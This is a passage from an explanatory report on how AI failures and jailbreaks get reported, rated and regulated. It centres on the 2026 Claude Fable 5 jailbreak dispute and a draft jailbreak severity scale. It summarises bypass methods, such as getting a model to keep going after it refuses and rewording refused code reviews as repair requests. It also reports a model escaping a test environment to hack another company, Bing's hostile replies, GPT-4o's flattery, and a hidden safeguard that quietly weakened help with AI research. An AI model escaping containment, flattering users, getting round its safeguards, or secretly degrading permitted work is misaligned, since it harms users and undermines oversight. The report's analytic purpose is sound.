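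Anonymous reporting offers some protection but makes it harder for staff to ask the reporter questions. Detailed reports also weaken anonymity, because a session identifier and exact times help engineers find both the conversation and the reporter's account.

A safe harbour lets researchers identify themselves with less risk. In Longpre and Appel's version, a company promises not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that they broke its rules of engagement. The bounty platform HackerOne has published a standard safe harbour, and the US Copyright Office allows some security research that copyright law would otherwise restrict. These protections are incomplete, and in 2026 Longpre and colleagues still called safe harbours essential.

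A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so someone who tests a jailbreak on five companies' models needs a promise from each. No company can give permission to break criminal law, either. In many places, merely possessing sexual images of children is a crime, including ones generated by a model, so a researcher could commit an offence by saving the evidence. FLARE-AI blocks reports of such images and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

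### Too many reports to read

Making it easier to report flaws also makes it easier to send bad reports, which someone has to sort from the valid ones. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Google blamed a large rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google promised an update in early 2027 and directed researchers to its other bounties.

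Before the open-source project curl closed its bug bounty in January, it received seven machine-written reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026). Valid reports can be overwhelming too. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports that AI tools have helped people find a record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release in the core of the Linux operating system, more than its maintainers can handle.

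A machine can write a plausible report in seconds, but a person may need hours to show that it's wrong. If a team receives 200 reports a week, spends two hours on each, and finds that 5% are valid, it needs ten full-time staff to identify ten flaws a week. Reports about models may take longer, because checking them can require a biologist or a Portuguese speaker. Security researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only by small changes to the prompt could flood a system. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of looking for exact matches.

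A company can reduce the load by accepting reports only from invited researchers, but that would exclude the nurse. For some kinds of flaws, checking the reported failure rate is a better filter. If the reported rate is 7%, the developer can run the prompts 100 times automatically. If that rate is accurate, the chance of seeing no failures is less than 0.1%. This works only if software can reliably recognise the failure and the model hasn't changed since the report.

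A service that sends one report to many companies could make the overload worse, since each would have to reject the same bad report. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse FLARE-AI in this way unless it has proper access controls.

### What developers must report by law

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but some laws require developers to report serious incidents to a government.

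| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health and violations of fundamental rights | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
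| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident narrowly, listing only four kinds. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The second and third are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or injury. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way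 that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is the only kind a developer must report before any harm occurs, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

A universal jailbreak reported by a bounty entrant would therefore not count unless someone used it to cause a catastrophe. The nurse's report wouldn't count either, and probably still wouldn't if a child had died. In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally hacked the AI company Hugging Face when one of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The law didn't cover that incident either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for similar incidents, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports.

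New York's 72-hour limit is much shorter than California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In a December 2025 memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor described an agreement to count the 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under that rule, a slow investigation would postpone the deadline. The two states define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

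SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to stop employees from telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This covers only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't release bounty entrants from their confidentiality agreements. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that companies hired to evaluate models get no protection from retaliation.

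Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in California. They must explain on the form why the incident qualifies, which may be difficult for someone who has seen only the model's replies. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. People can't obtain the reports through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), but from 2027 the office must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year. New York's law will also allow the public to report incidents, according to IRMI. In the EU, people can complain to a national authority if they think a company has broken the AI Act.

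## Who decides how serious a reported jailbreak is?

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one reported jailbreak was, and as a result Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, went offline for nearly three weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak, and Amazon had reported it to Anthropic privately. AI developers had no agreed way of rating jailbreaks, so people could look at the same model replies and disagree about whether they were dangerous.

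### The launch and the first claimed jailbreak

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. A small group of organisations that defend important software got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, through Project Glasswing, and everyone else got Fable 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and warned that some of the redirected requests would be harmless.

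These safeguards mattered a lot because in April Anthropic had kept a similar model from the public, considering its hacking skills too dangerous. Before Fable 5's release, participants in Anthropic's bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the 3/n rule, that rules out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. Outside testing organisations didn't find one either, although Anthropic said the UK's AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first test.

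Shortly after Fable 5 launched, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of replies about hacking, chemistry and explosives, and what were supposedly the model's secret instructions.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a real jailbreak. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but hadn't disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. It also said that some of the replies hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It is plausible that some replies came from another model, because Opus 4.8 answers many of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers catch, but outsiders can't confirm this because only Anthropic can check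 its records.

The two sides also used different definitions. In the ordinary sense, a jailbreak is any prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, including its trained refusals. Anthropic counts only prompts that defeat its core safeguards and elicit meaningful help with something very dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. Pliny may have jailbroken the model only in the ordinary sense.

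### Limits that users couldn't see

Meanwhile, users were objecting to another safeguard, which they had found in Anthropic's 319-page system card for Fable 5, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Under this safeguard, Fable 5 would give weaker help with some work on developing advanced AI, without telling the user. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called this "shockingly hostile".

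Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company apologised and promised to show users when it passed such requests to Opus 4.8. The company continued to restrict those requests. Its explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer. Hidden safeguards could be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests.

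That is an advantage, but a hidden safeguard also prevents people from reporting its mistakes. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or the safeguard limited its answer. If Anthropic hadn't mentioned the policy in the system card, users might have taken months to notice it. The visible safeguards also caused trouble for professional testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

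### How Amazon's report reached the government

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first members of Project Glasswing. In the week of the launch, its researchers got Fable 5 to do security work that its classifiers normally block. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

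This version comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Both versions could be true, since officials may have wanted Amazon's opinion before Jassy offered it. In both accounts, Amazon warned the government on 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release, so Anthropic had very little time to respond to the private report before officials heard about it.

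Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It doesn't name them or say what they reported. Semafor, also citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and that Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

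### The order of 12 June

By Friday evening the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. President Trump approved the restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

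In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, Anthropic complained that the order didn't specify the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. People on the two sides describe the hours before the order very differently.

| Time on 12 June (US Eastern) | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
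| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model | An administration official, quoted by Axios |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details | A source at Anthropic, quoted by Axios |
| 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order | Anthropic |
| 9.59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering Willison's automated requests | Willison |

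David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's version on X that weekend. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 a security threat. Another source told Axios that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times beforehand and they hadn't objected.

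Neither side disputes that Anthropic kept the model online while arguing that the finding was minor. Officials saw this as part of the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had "taken it seriously" and moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

### What the researchers had shown

Amazon's report isn't public. Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her, but the company did choose her as a reader.

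Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models open-source code with known security flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She argues that this wasn't a jailbreak, because people who defend software need a model to find flaws, repair them and check the repairs. In her view, any attempt to stop Fable 5 from doing this would make it worse at defence.

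Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is harder to describe as ordinary defence. The code may be what Moussouris calls a test script, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it fails. Still, Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block.

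Anthropic's main defence is that weaker models could do the same things. In tests by its staff, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the reported flaws. The staff also tested eight models on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak would have given an attacker nothing that other models didn't already provide.

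Dozens of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter calling on the government to "Free Fable". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their view that such models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Their letter is weaker evidence about this particular finding, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

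The comparison with weaker models leaves open whether the same approach would have worked on a difficult flaw that only Fable 5 could find. The researchers sensibly used known and planted flaws, because they could check the answers, but many models may have been able to find those flaws. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5, but its post doesn't describe a test on harder code.

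The government's concern makes most sense as a worry about those harder cases. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't the same kind of threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, the jailbreak was serious because of how capable the model was, even if the researchers had used the jailbreak only for easy tasks. Anthropic instead judged it by what the researchers had obtained.

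A test on harder code could have narrowed this disagreement within days. The government could have asked for that test before issuing the order, or published its own technical case. Anthropic could also have paused access while it investigated, though that would have meant withdrawing a popular product over a finding it considered harmless. It argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak, none could release a new one.

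Other critics objected to how the government made its decision. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, and was on "very shaky legal ground". Senator Mark Warner said that such restrictions might sometimes be justified but needed clear and consistent rules. He also questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. The administration had earlier labelled the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied that this was connected to the order. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government, according to Nolan. Companies that expect a shutdown order have a reason not to disclose their models' failures.

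Not everyone outside government accepted Anthropic's view that its safeguards had held. The security expert Bruce Schneier treats the bypass as a fact in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post on his blog, Schneier on Security.

### The fix and its cost

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

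By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the reply may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, the government's testers rated them more highly than the officials who ordered the shutdown did.

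The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks or a determined person's variations on this one. In Shen and colleagues' 2023 tests, automatically rewording jailbreak prompts made many of them work again after OpenAI had apparently learned to recognise them. Anthropic's classifiers are far more advanced than anything OpenAI used then, but Anthropic hasn't published how many test prompts it used or how much they varied.

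A block rate per attempt can also make a system seem safer than it is, because an attacker can keep trying. But a prompt that fails once may keep failing, and Anthropic's monitoring may catch someone who tries many times.

The figure also doesn't include the effect on other users. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it hasn't published how many. Moussouris's warning was partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique, which she had said nobody could meaningfully do, but this made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary work on code. After the model returned, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from doing their jobs.

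### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic could call the finding minor because its classifiers are designed to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin reduces the number of harmful requests that get through, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three kinds by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request in the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one, but not a clearly harmful one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, such as help with a particular kind of attack. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor, including Amazon's.

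Under this system, a cautious developer will tend to receive more jailbreak reports. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and only one blocks requests to find simple flaws in code. A researcher who gets the restricted model to find such a flaw has discovered a jailbreak, even though the other model would have found it when asked. If governments treat every bypass as equally serious, they give developers a reason to narrow their safety margins, which would reduce the number of bypasses without making anyone safer.

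But developers decide where their own margins end. A company embarrassed by a jailbreak could say afterwards that it had only blocked the behaviour out of caution. Anthropic has made this harder for itself by publishing a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block and what they should allow. Even so, some boundaries depend on judgement. For example, finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other models or tools can find it, and high-risk if they can't easily do so. Two people who haven't tested the other models can apply that rule to the same reply and disagree.

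### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Security engineers share a system for rating flaws in ordinary software, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score of up to 10. Jailbreaks have no equivalent, so in July Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It had been working on the scale with other members of Project Glasswing, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

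Whoever rates a jailbreak scores it on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
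| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

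The first and third axes concern different skills. One jailbreak might be easy for anyone to use but produce nothing that helps an experienced hacker, while another might need an expert in prompting but produce attacks that few hackers could write themselves. Mistakes in the output also lower the capability gain. If the model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the skill to pick out those two.

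The rater adds up the four scores, and the total gives a minimum level. Anthropic would let people set the final level above this minimum, but not below it.

If the capability gain is zero, however, the rater stops there and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Without this rule, a famous jailbreak that worked every time on many subjects but produced only textbook information could get a high total from the other three axes. The rule is needed because the scale adds its scores, whereas multiplying them would make the total zero whenever the capability gain was zero.

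Adding up points can also underrate a jailbreak. One that produced expert-level work would get the maximum of four points for capability gain. But if it worked on only one flaw, took great skill to use and stayed secret, it might get no other points, even if the flaw were in software that thousands of hospitals use. To address this, Anthropic can raise the level. Its listed reasons for doing so include finding a new critical flaw in widely used software, even with a narrow or unreliable technique.

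### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is software that many programs use to record events. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Security researchers at Alibaba discovered it on 24 November 2021, and it received a CVSS score of 10 out of 10 (IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*).

In the example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Two of the three versions are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw. In those versions, the jailbreak gives an attacker a new ability, so the rater goes on to score the other axes.

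In the third version, someone does the same thing with a model today. Log4Shell is now well known and every security scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero, and the rater stops and records CJS-0. The model has behaved the same way each time. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10 because CVSS rates the flaw itself, whereas Anthropic's scale rates what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options.

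By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding resembles the third version, because weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The capability gain would then be zero, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. The scale, which Anthropic drafted, therefore supports Anthropic's side of the June dispute. An official worried about what the technique might do on harder code would need evidence from such code to argue for a higher capability gain.

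### What the score depends on

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible for triage. If attackers can get the same help from a model that anyone can use, fixing the jailbreak protects nobody, and staff time is better spent on something else. But if a rival company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 become less severe on this scale without anyone fixing them, even though attackers have more help than before.

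The comparison could also excuse every developer from fixing its jailbreak. If three companies' models can all be tricked into writing the same attack, each company can point to the other two and score its own jailbreak at zero. To prevent this, the rater would have to compare each jailbreak only with what other models do without a jailbreak. Anthropic made that comparison in June, when it said that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. The draft is less specific and refers only to the tools and information that attackers already have.

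Somebody also has to test the other models. If the developer does this itself, it has an interest in finding that they can do the same, and it may know the jailbreak of its own model much better than an outsider does. Cattell and colleagues proposed an independent panel for disputes about flaws, but Anthropic's draft has no such panel and doesn't specify who makes the final decision to raise a severity level.

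A jailbreak's discoverability score depends partly on whether the finder keeps it secret. The score is zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, and the maximum if it becomes public. Public techniques are more dangerous because more people can copy them. But a researcher who reports a jailbreak privately may get a lower rating, and therefore a slower response, than one who posts it on X, and researchers who learn this may decide to post first.

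The rule also gives conflicting scores for simple jailbreaks. A technique should get the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, but zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Amazon's technique probably met both conditions at first. Someone who has just seen Fable 5 refuse to review some code might well ask it to fix the code instead. By the following Monday, four days after Jassy spoke to Bessent, Moussouris had described the approach publicly, so its discoverability score would have been high in any case. For simple techniques, it would be safer to assume that other people will soon make the same discovery, even if the finder keeps it confidential.

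The scale covers only cybersecurity. It can't be used to rate a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon, or to compare that jailbreak with one that helps someone attack a bank's computers. It also doesn't cover failures that harm ordinary users, such as a wrong drug dose.

### Who would use the scale

Anthropic wants companies and governments to use the same severity scale so that officials know when to act. It has promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. An official who hears about a jailbreak from Anthropic, along with test results, may be less likely to act on a phone call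 from another company.

Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft and wants to turn it into an agreed standard. Even then it would be voluntary, so officials could ignore a low score, just as they rejected Anthropic's assessment in June. One official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release, and another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical evidence.

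## How quickly are failures found, and how many stay hidden?

Developers can rate and fix only the failures they know about. There are four delays between a model's release and the fix for a failure: the time until the failure first occurs, until someone notices it, until a useful report reaches the developer, and until the developer fixes it. These delays can differ greatly. A popular chatbot may produce a rare failure within minutes of its launch, but the developer may not hear about it for months.

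### A simple model for ordinary use

Suppose that users send N messages a day, that a failure occurs in a share p of them, and that a share r of those failures leads to a report that the developer reads. On average, the developer gets N × p × r useful reports of the failure each day. The average wait for the first one is therefore:

mean days to the first useful report = 1/(N × p × r)

Suppose a model is used 1 billion times a day, a particular failure occurs once in every 10 million uses, and 1 in 10,000 of those failures leads to a useful report. The failure then occurs 100 times a day, but the first useful report takes 100 days on average. The first failure occurs about 15 minutes after launch on average, so nearly all of the delay is between the first failure and the first useful report.

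By the time of that report, the failure will have happened about 10,000 times. That is 1/r, so it doesn't depend on how busy the service is or how rare the failure is. On a busier service, the report comes sooner, but just as many users encounter the failure before then.

The 100 days are an average. If reports arrive independently and at a constant rate, half of such failures will be reported within 69 days, and 5% will take more than 300. Staff may also dismiss a single complaint as a fluke. If they need three reports before they investigate, the average wait is 300 days.

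On a small service, such as a company's own chatbot that handles a million messages a day, the same failure would occur once every ten days, and the first useful report would take about 270 years. The company will have replaced the model long before then. Even on the large service, a model that stays in use for 180 days has about a 17% chance of being retired before anyone usefully reports this failure. For a failure ten times rarer, the chance is about 84%.

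The value of r in these examples is invented, but a developer could estimate r for a failure it knows about. If an audit of live traffic suggests that the failure happened 3 million times in a month, and staff read 30 useful reports of it, r is 1 in 100,000. It is probably lower for failures that nobody has noticed. It also varies between groups of users and can jump when a failure gets into the news and people start looking for it.

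The formula is least useful for common failures. If 1% of replies are bad and r is still 1 in 10,000, a service with a billion messages a day gets 1,000 useful reports a day, and the first arrives within minutes. But OpenAI needed about three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. The rollout took up part of that time, and OpenAI presumably spent much of the rest working out what the feedback meant.

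### Why deliberate searchers don't fit

The formula assumes that people run into failures by chance while doing something else. Searchers deliberately try unusual messages, so p is a poor predictor of how soon they will succeed. The reporting rate also depends on why they are searching, ranging from nearly every success for people who want a bounty to none for people who want to misuse the model.

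Searchers also learn from partial successes what to try next, so their chance of success per attempt rises. This may partly explain why all four winners of Anthropic's February 2025 challenge succeeded in its last two days.

Software testers have studied the same effect in fuzzers, programs that feed generated inputs to other software to make it fail. A greybox fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new parts of the code and alters them, much as jailbreakers alter a prompt that partly works. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that this makes the chance of hitting a specific error rise over time. Estimates that assume a constant chance substantially understated the remaining risk, and making the software as safe as they suggested could take orders of magnitude more testing. For the same reason, few or no reports in the first week of a bounty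 are weak evidence that a model is secure.

Hours of skilled work are a better measure of how thoroughly a model has been searched for failures than days since its release. A famous new model may get thousands of those hours in its first week, while an obscure one may never get that many.

### How long known failures took

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. It had worked with the underlying model, GPT-4, for months before OpenAI released the model publicly in March. People on the waiting list began getting access to the chatbot in the week after the announcement, and by 15 February their strange conversations with it had spread widely online. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, quotes one of the chatbot's replies in his headline: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

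In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft said that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its intended tone. Microsoft thought that very long chats might confuse the model about which question it was answering. It also said that people were using the chatbot for entertainment, which it hadn't fully foreseen. That suggests a gap in pre-release testing, because someone testing a search engine will probably ask a few questions and stop.

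User ratings revealed little about the problems. TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days of testing* reports that 71% of users gave the AI's answers a thumbs-up in the same week. Public posts were more informative. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* notes that many users had described such problems online.

The date of the fix is less clear. *A Fascinating Chat with New Bing* (2023) describes a discussion of logic with Bing on 14 February. By 25 March, Bing would start to answer the same questions, then cut itself off and ask to change the subject. Microsoft had therefore changed something within six weeks, but the change also stopped a harmless conversation.

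| Failure | Time to discovery | Time to a fix | Why it was fast or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, June 2026 | Within three days of release | 22 days after release, when the model returned with a new classifier | Skilled researchers tested a prominent model immediately |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | About three days after the rollout began | Three days to a first change, five to restore the old version | Anyone could run into it, whatever they asked about |
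| Bing's behaviour in long chats, February 2023 | About a week after the announcement | Six weeks at most | Users held long conversations and posted the results |
| Universal jailbreak of Anthropic's test classifiers, February 2025 | More than five days into a seven-day challenge | None needed in a live product | Participants had to learn what worked |
| "Anarchy" jailbreak prompts, April 2023 | 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit | Most known jailbreaks failed on GPT-3.5's November version | Members asked one another to keep the prompts private |
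| Bias in Twitter's image cropping | About 20 months from an early complaint to a large public investigation | Twitter promised changes soon after the investigation | The early complaint drew only a handful of people |

These times aren't strictly comparable because some start at a product's release and others at the first known post. A failure may also have been known privately before either date.

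### Failures that have no discovery date

The table includes only failures that somebody has found. Undiscovered failures have no discovery date, so the average for known cases makes discovery look faster than it is.

Studying only known failures can greatly understate how long failures take to find. Suppose a model has 100 failures at launch. Half are easy to find and take 10 days on average, and half are hard and take 1,000. After a year, people will have found all of the easy ones and about 15 of the hard ones. The average time to discovery is about 48 days for those 65, but 505 days for all 100. Someone who studied only the known failures would underestimate the average by a factor of about ten, even if every recorded date was correct.

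*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study of ordinary software by the research institute RAND, shows how to avoid this mistake. It used a private group's records, covering 2002 to 2016, of more than 200 exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. All of the exploits used zero-days, which are flaws with no public fix, and more than half of these flaws were still publicly unknown at the time of the analysis. According to Threatpost, Ablon called it the first such study that didn't rely on manufactured data or already discovered flaws.

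Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The method counts each secret flaw for as long as researchers can observe it. If 100 flaws are secret at the start of a year and 6 become public, 94% stay secret. If researchers can still observe 80 of the remaining secret flaws the next year and 10 become public, 87.5% stay secret. Multiplying the two percentages gives an 82% chance that a flaw stays secret for two years. A flaw that never becomes public is counted in every year until the study ends, so researchers don't have to guess when it will be discovered.

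The exploits had an average life of 6.9 years. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. After one year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts this share at under 1% for the first 90 days and 40% for the whole period, so the share of flaws found means little without a stated time period. The Intercept (2017) reports that serious flaws, and flaws in widely available programs, didn't come to light any sooner than others.

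These lifetimes start when the private group found each flaw, so the flaws had been in the software even longer. But the group was looking for flaws it could exploit, and those may be unusually hard to find. Lawfare also warns that the collection is small and may not be typical.

An AI developer could run a similar study on its own model. It would record the day its staff found each failure in live traffic and the day, if any, a user reported it. Many failures would leave the study early because the developer fixed them before any user reported them, but survival analysis can handle that too.

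### What repeated reports reveal

Developers can also judge how many faults remain undiscovered by how often people report the same ones. If nearly every report describes a fault that staff already know, there are probably few reportable faults left to find, but if most reports describe something new, there are probably many.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many insect species live in a forest from the ones they trap. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing. Its central idea is that nearly all the information about undiscovered species comes from the species seen only once or twice.

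Suppose a developer has received 200 reports that describe 120 distinct faults. Ninety of the faults appear in one report each, 20 appear in two each, and the other 10 account for the remaining 70 reports.

The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next report will describe a new fault. It is the number of faults seen once divided by the number of reports, or 90/200 = 45%. The reasoning is that if the 200 reports were put in random order, the last one would have a 45% chance of describing a fault that appears in none of the others, because 90 of the 200 do. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

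The expected number of reports until the next new fault is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. At ten reports a day, the developer would learn of a new fault roughly every five hours. If only 2 of the 200 reports described faults seen once, the next new fault would take about 100 reports to appear.

Another estimator, Chao1, gives a lower limit on the number of faults that nobody has reported. If f1 is the number of faults reported once and f2 the number reported twice, the limit is approximately f1²/(2 × f2). Here that is 90²/(2 × 20), or about 200 unreported faults in addition to the 120 known ones.

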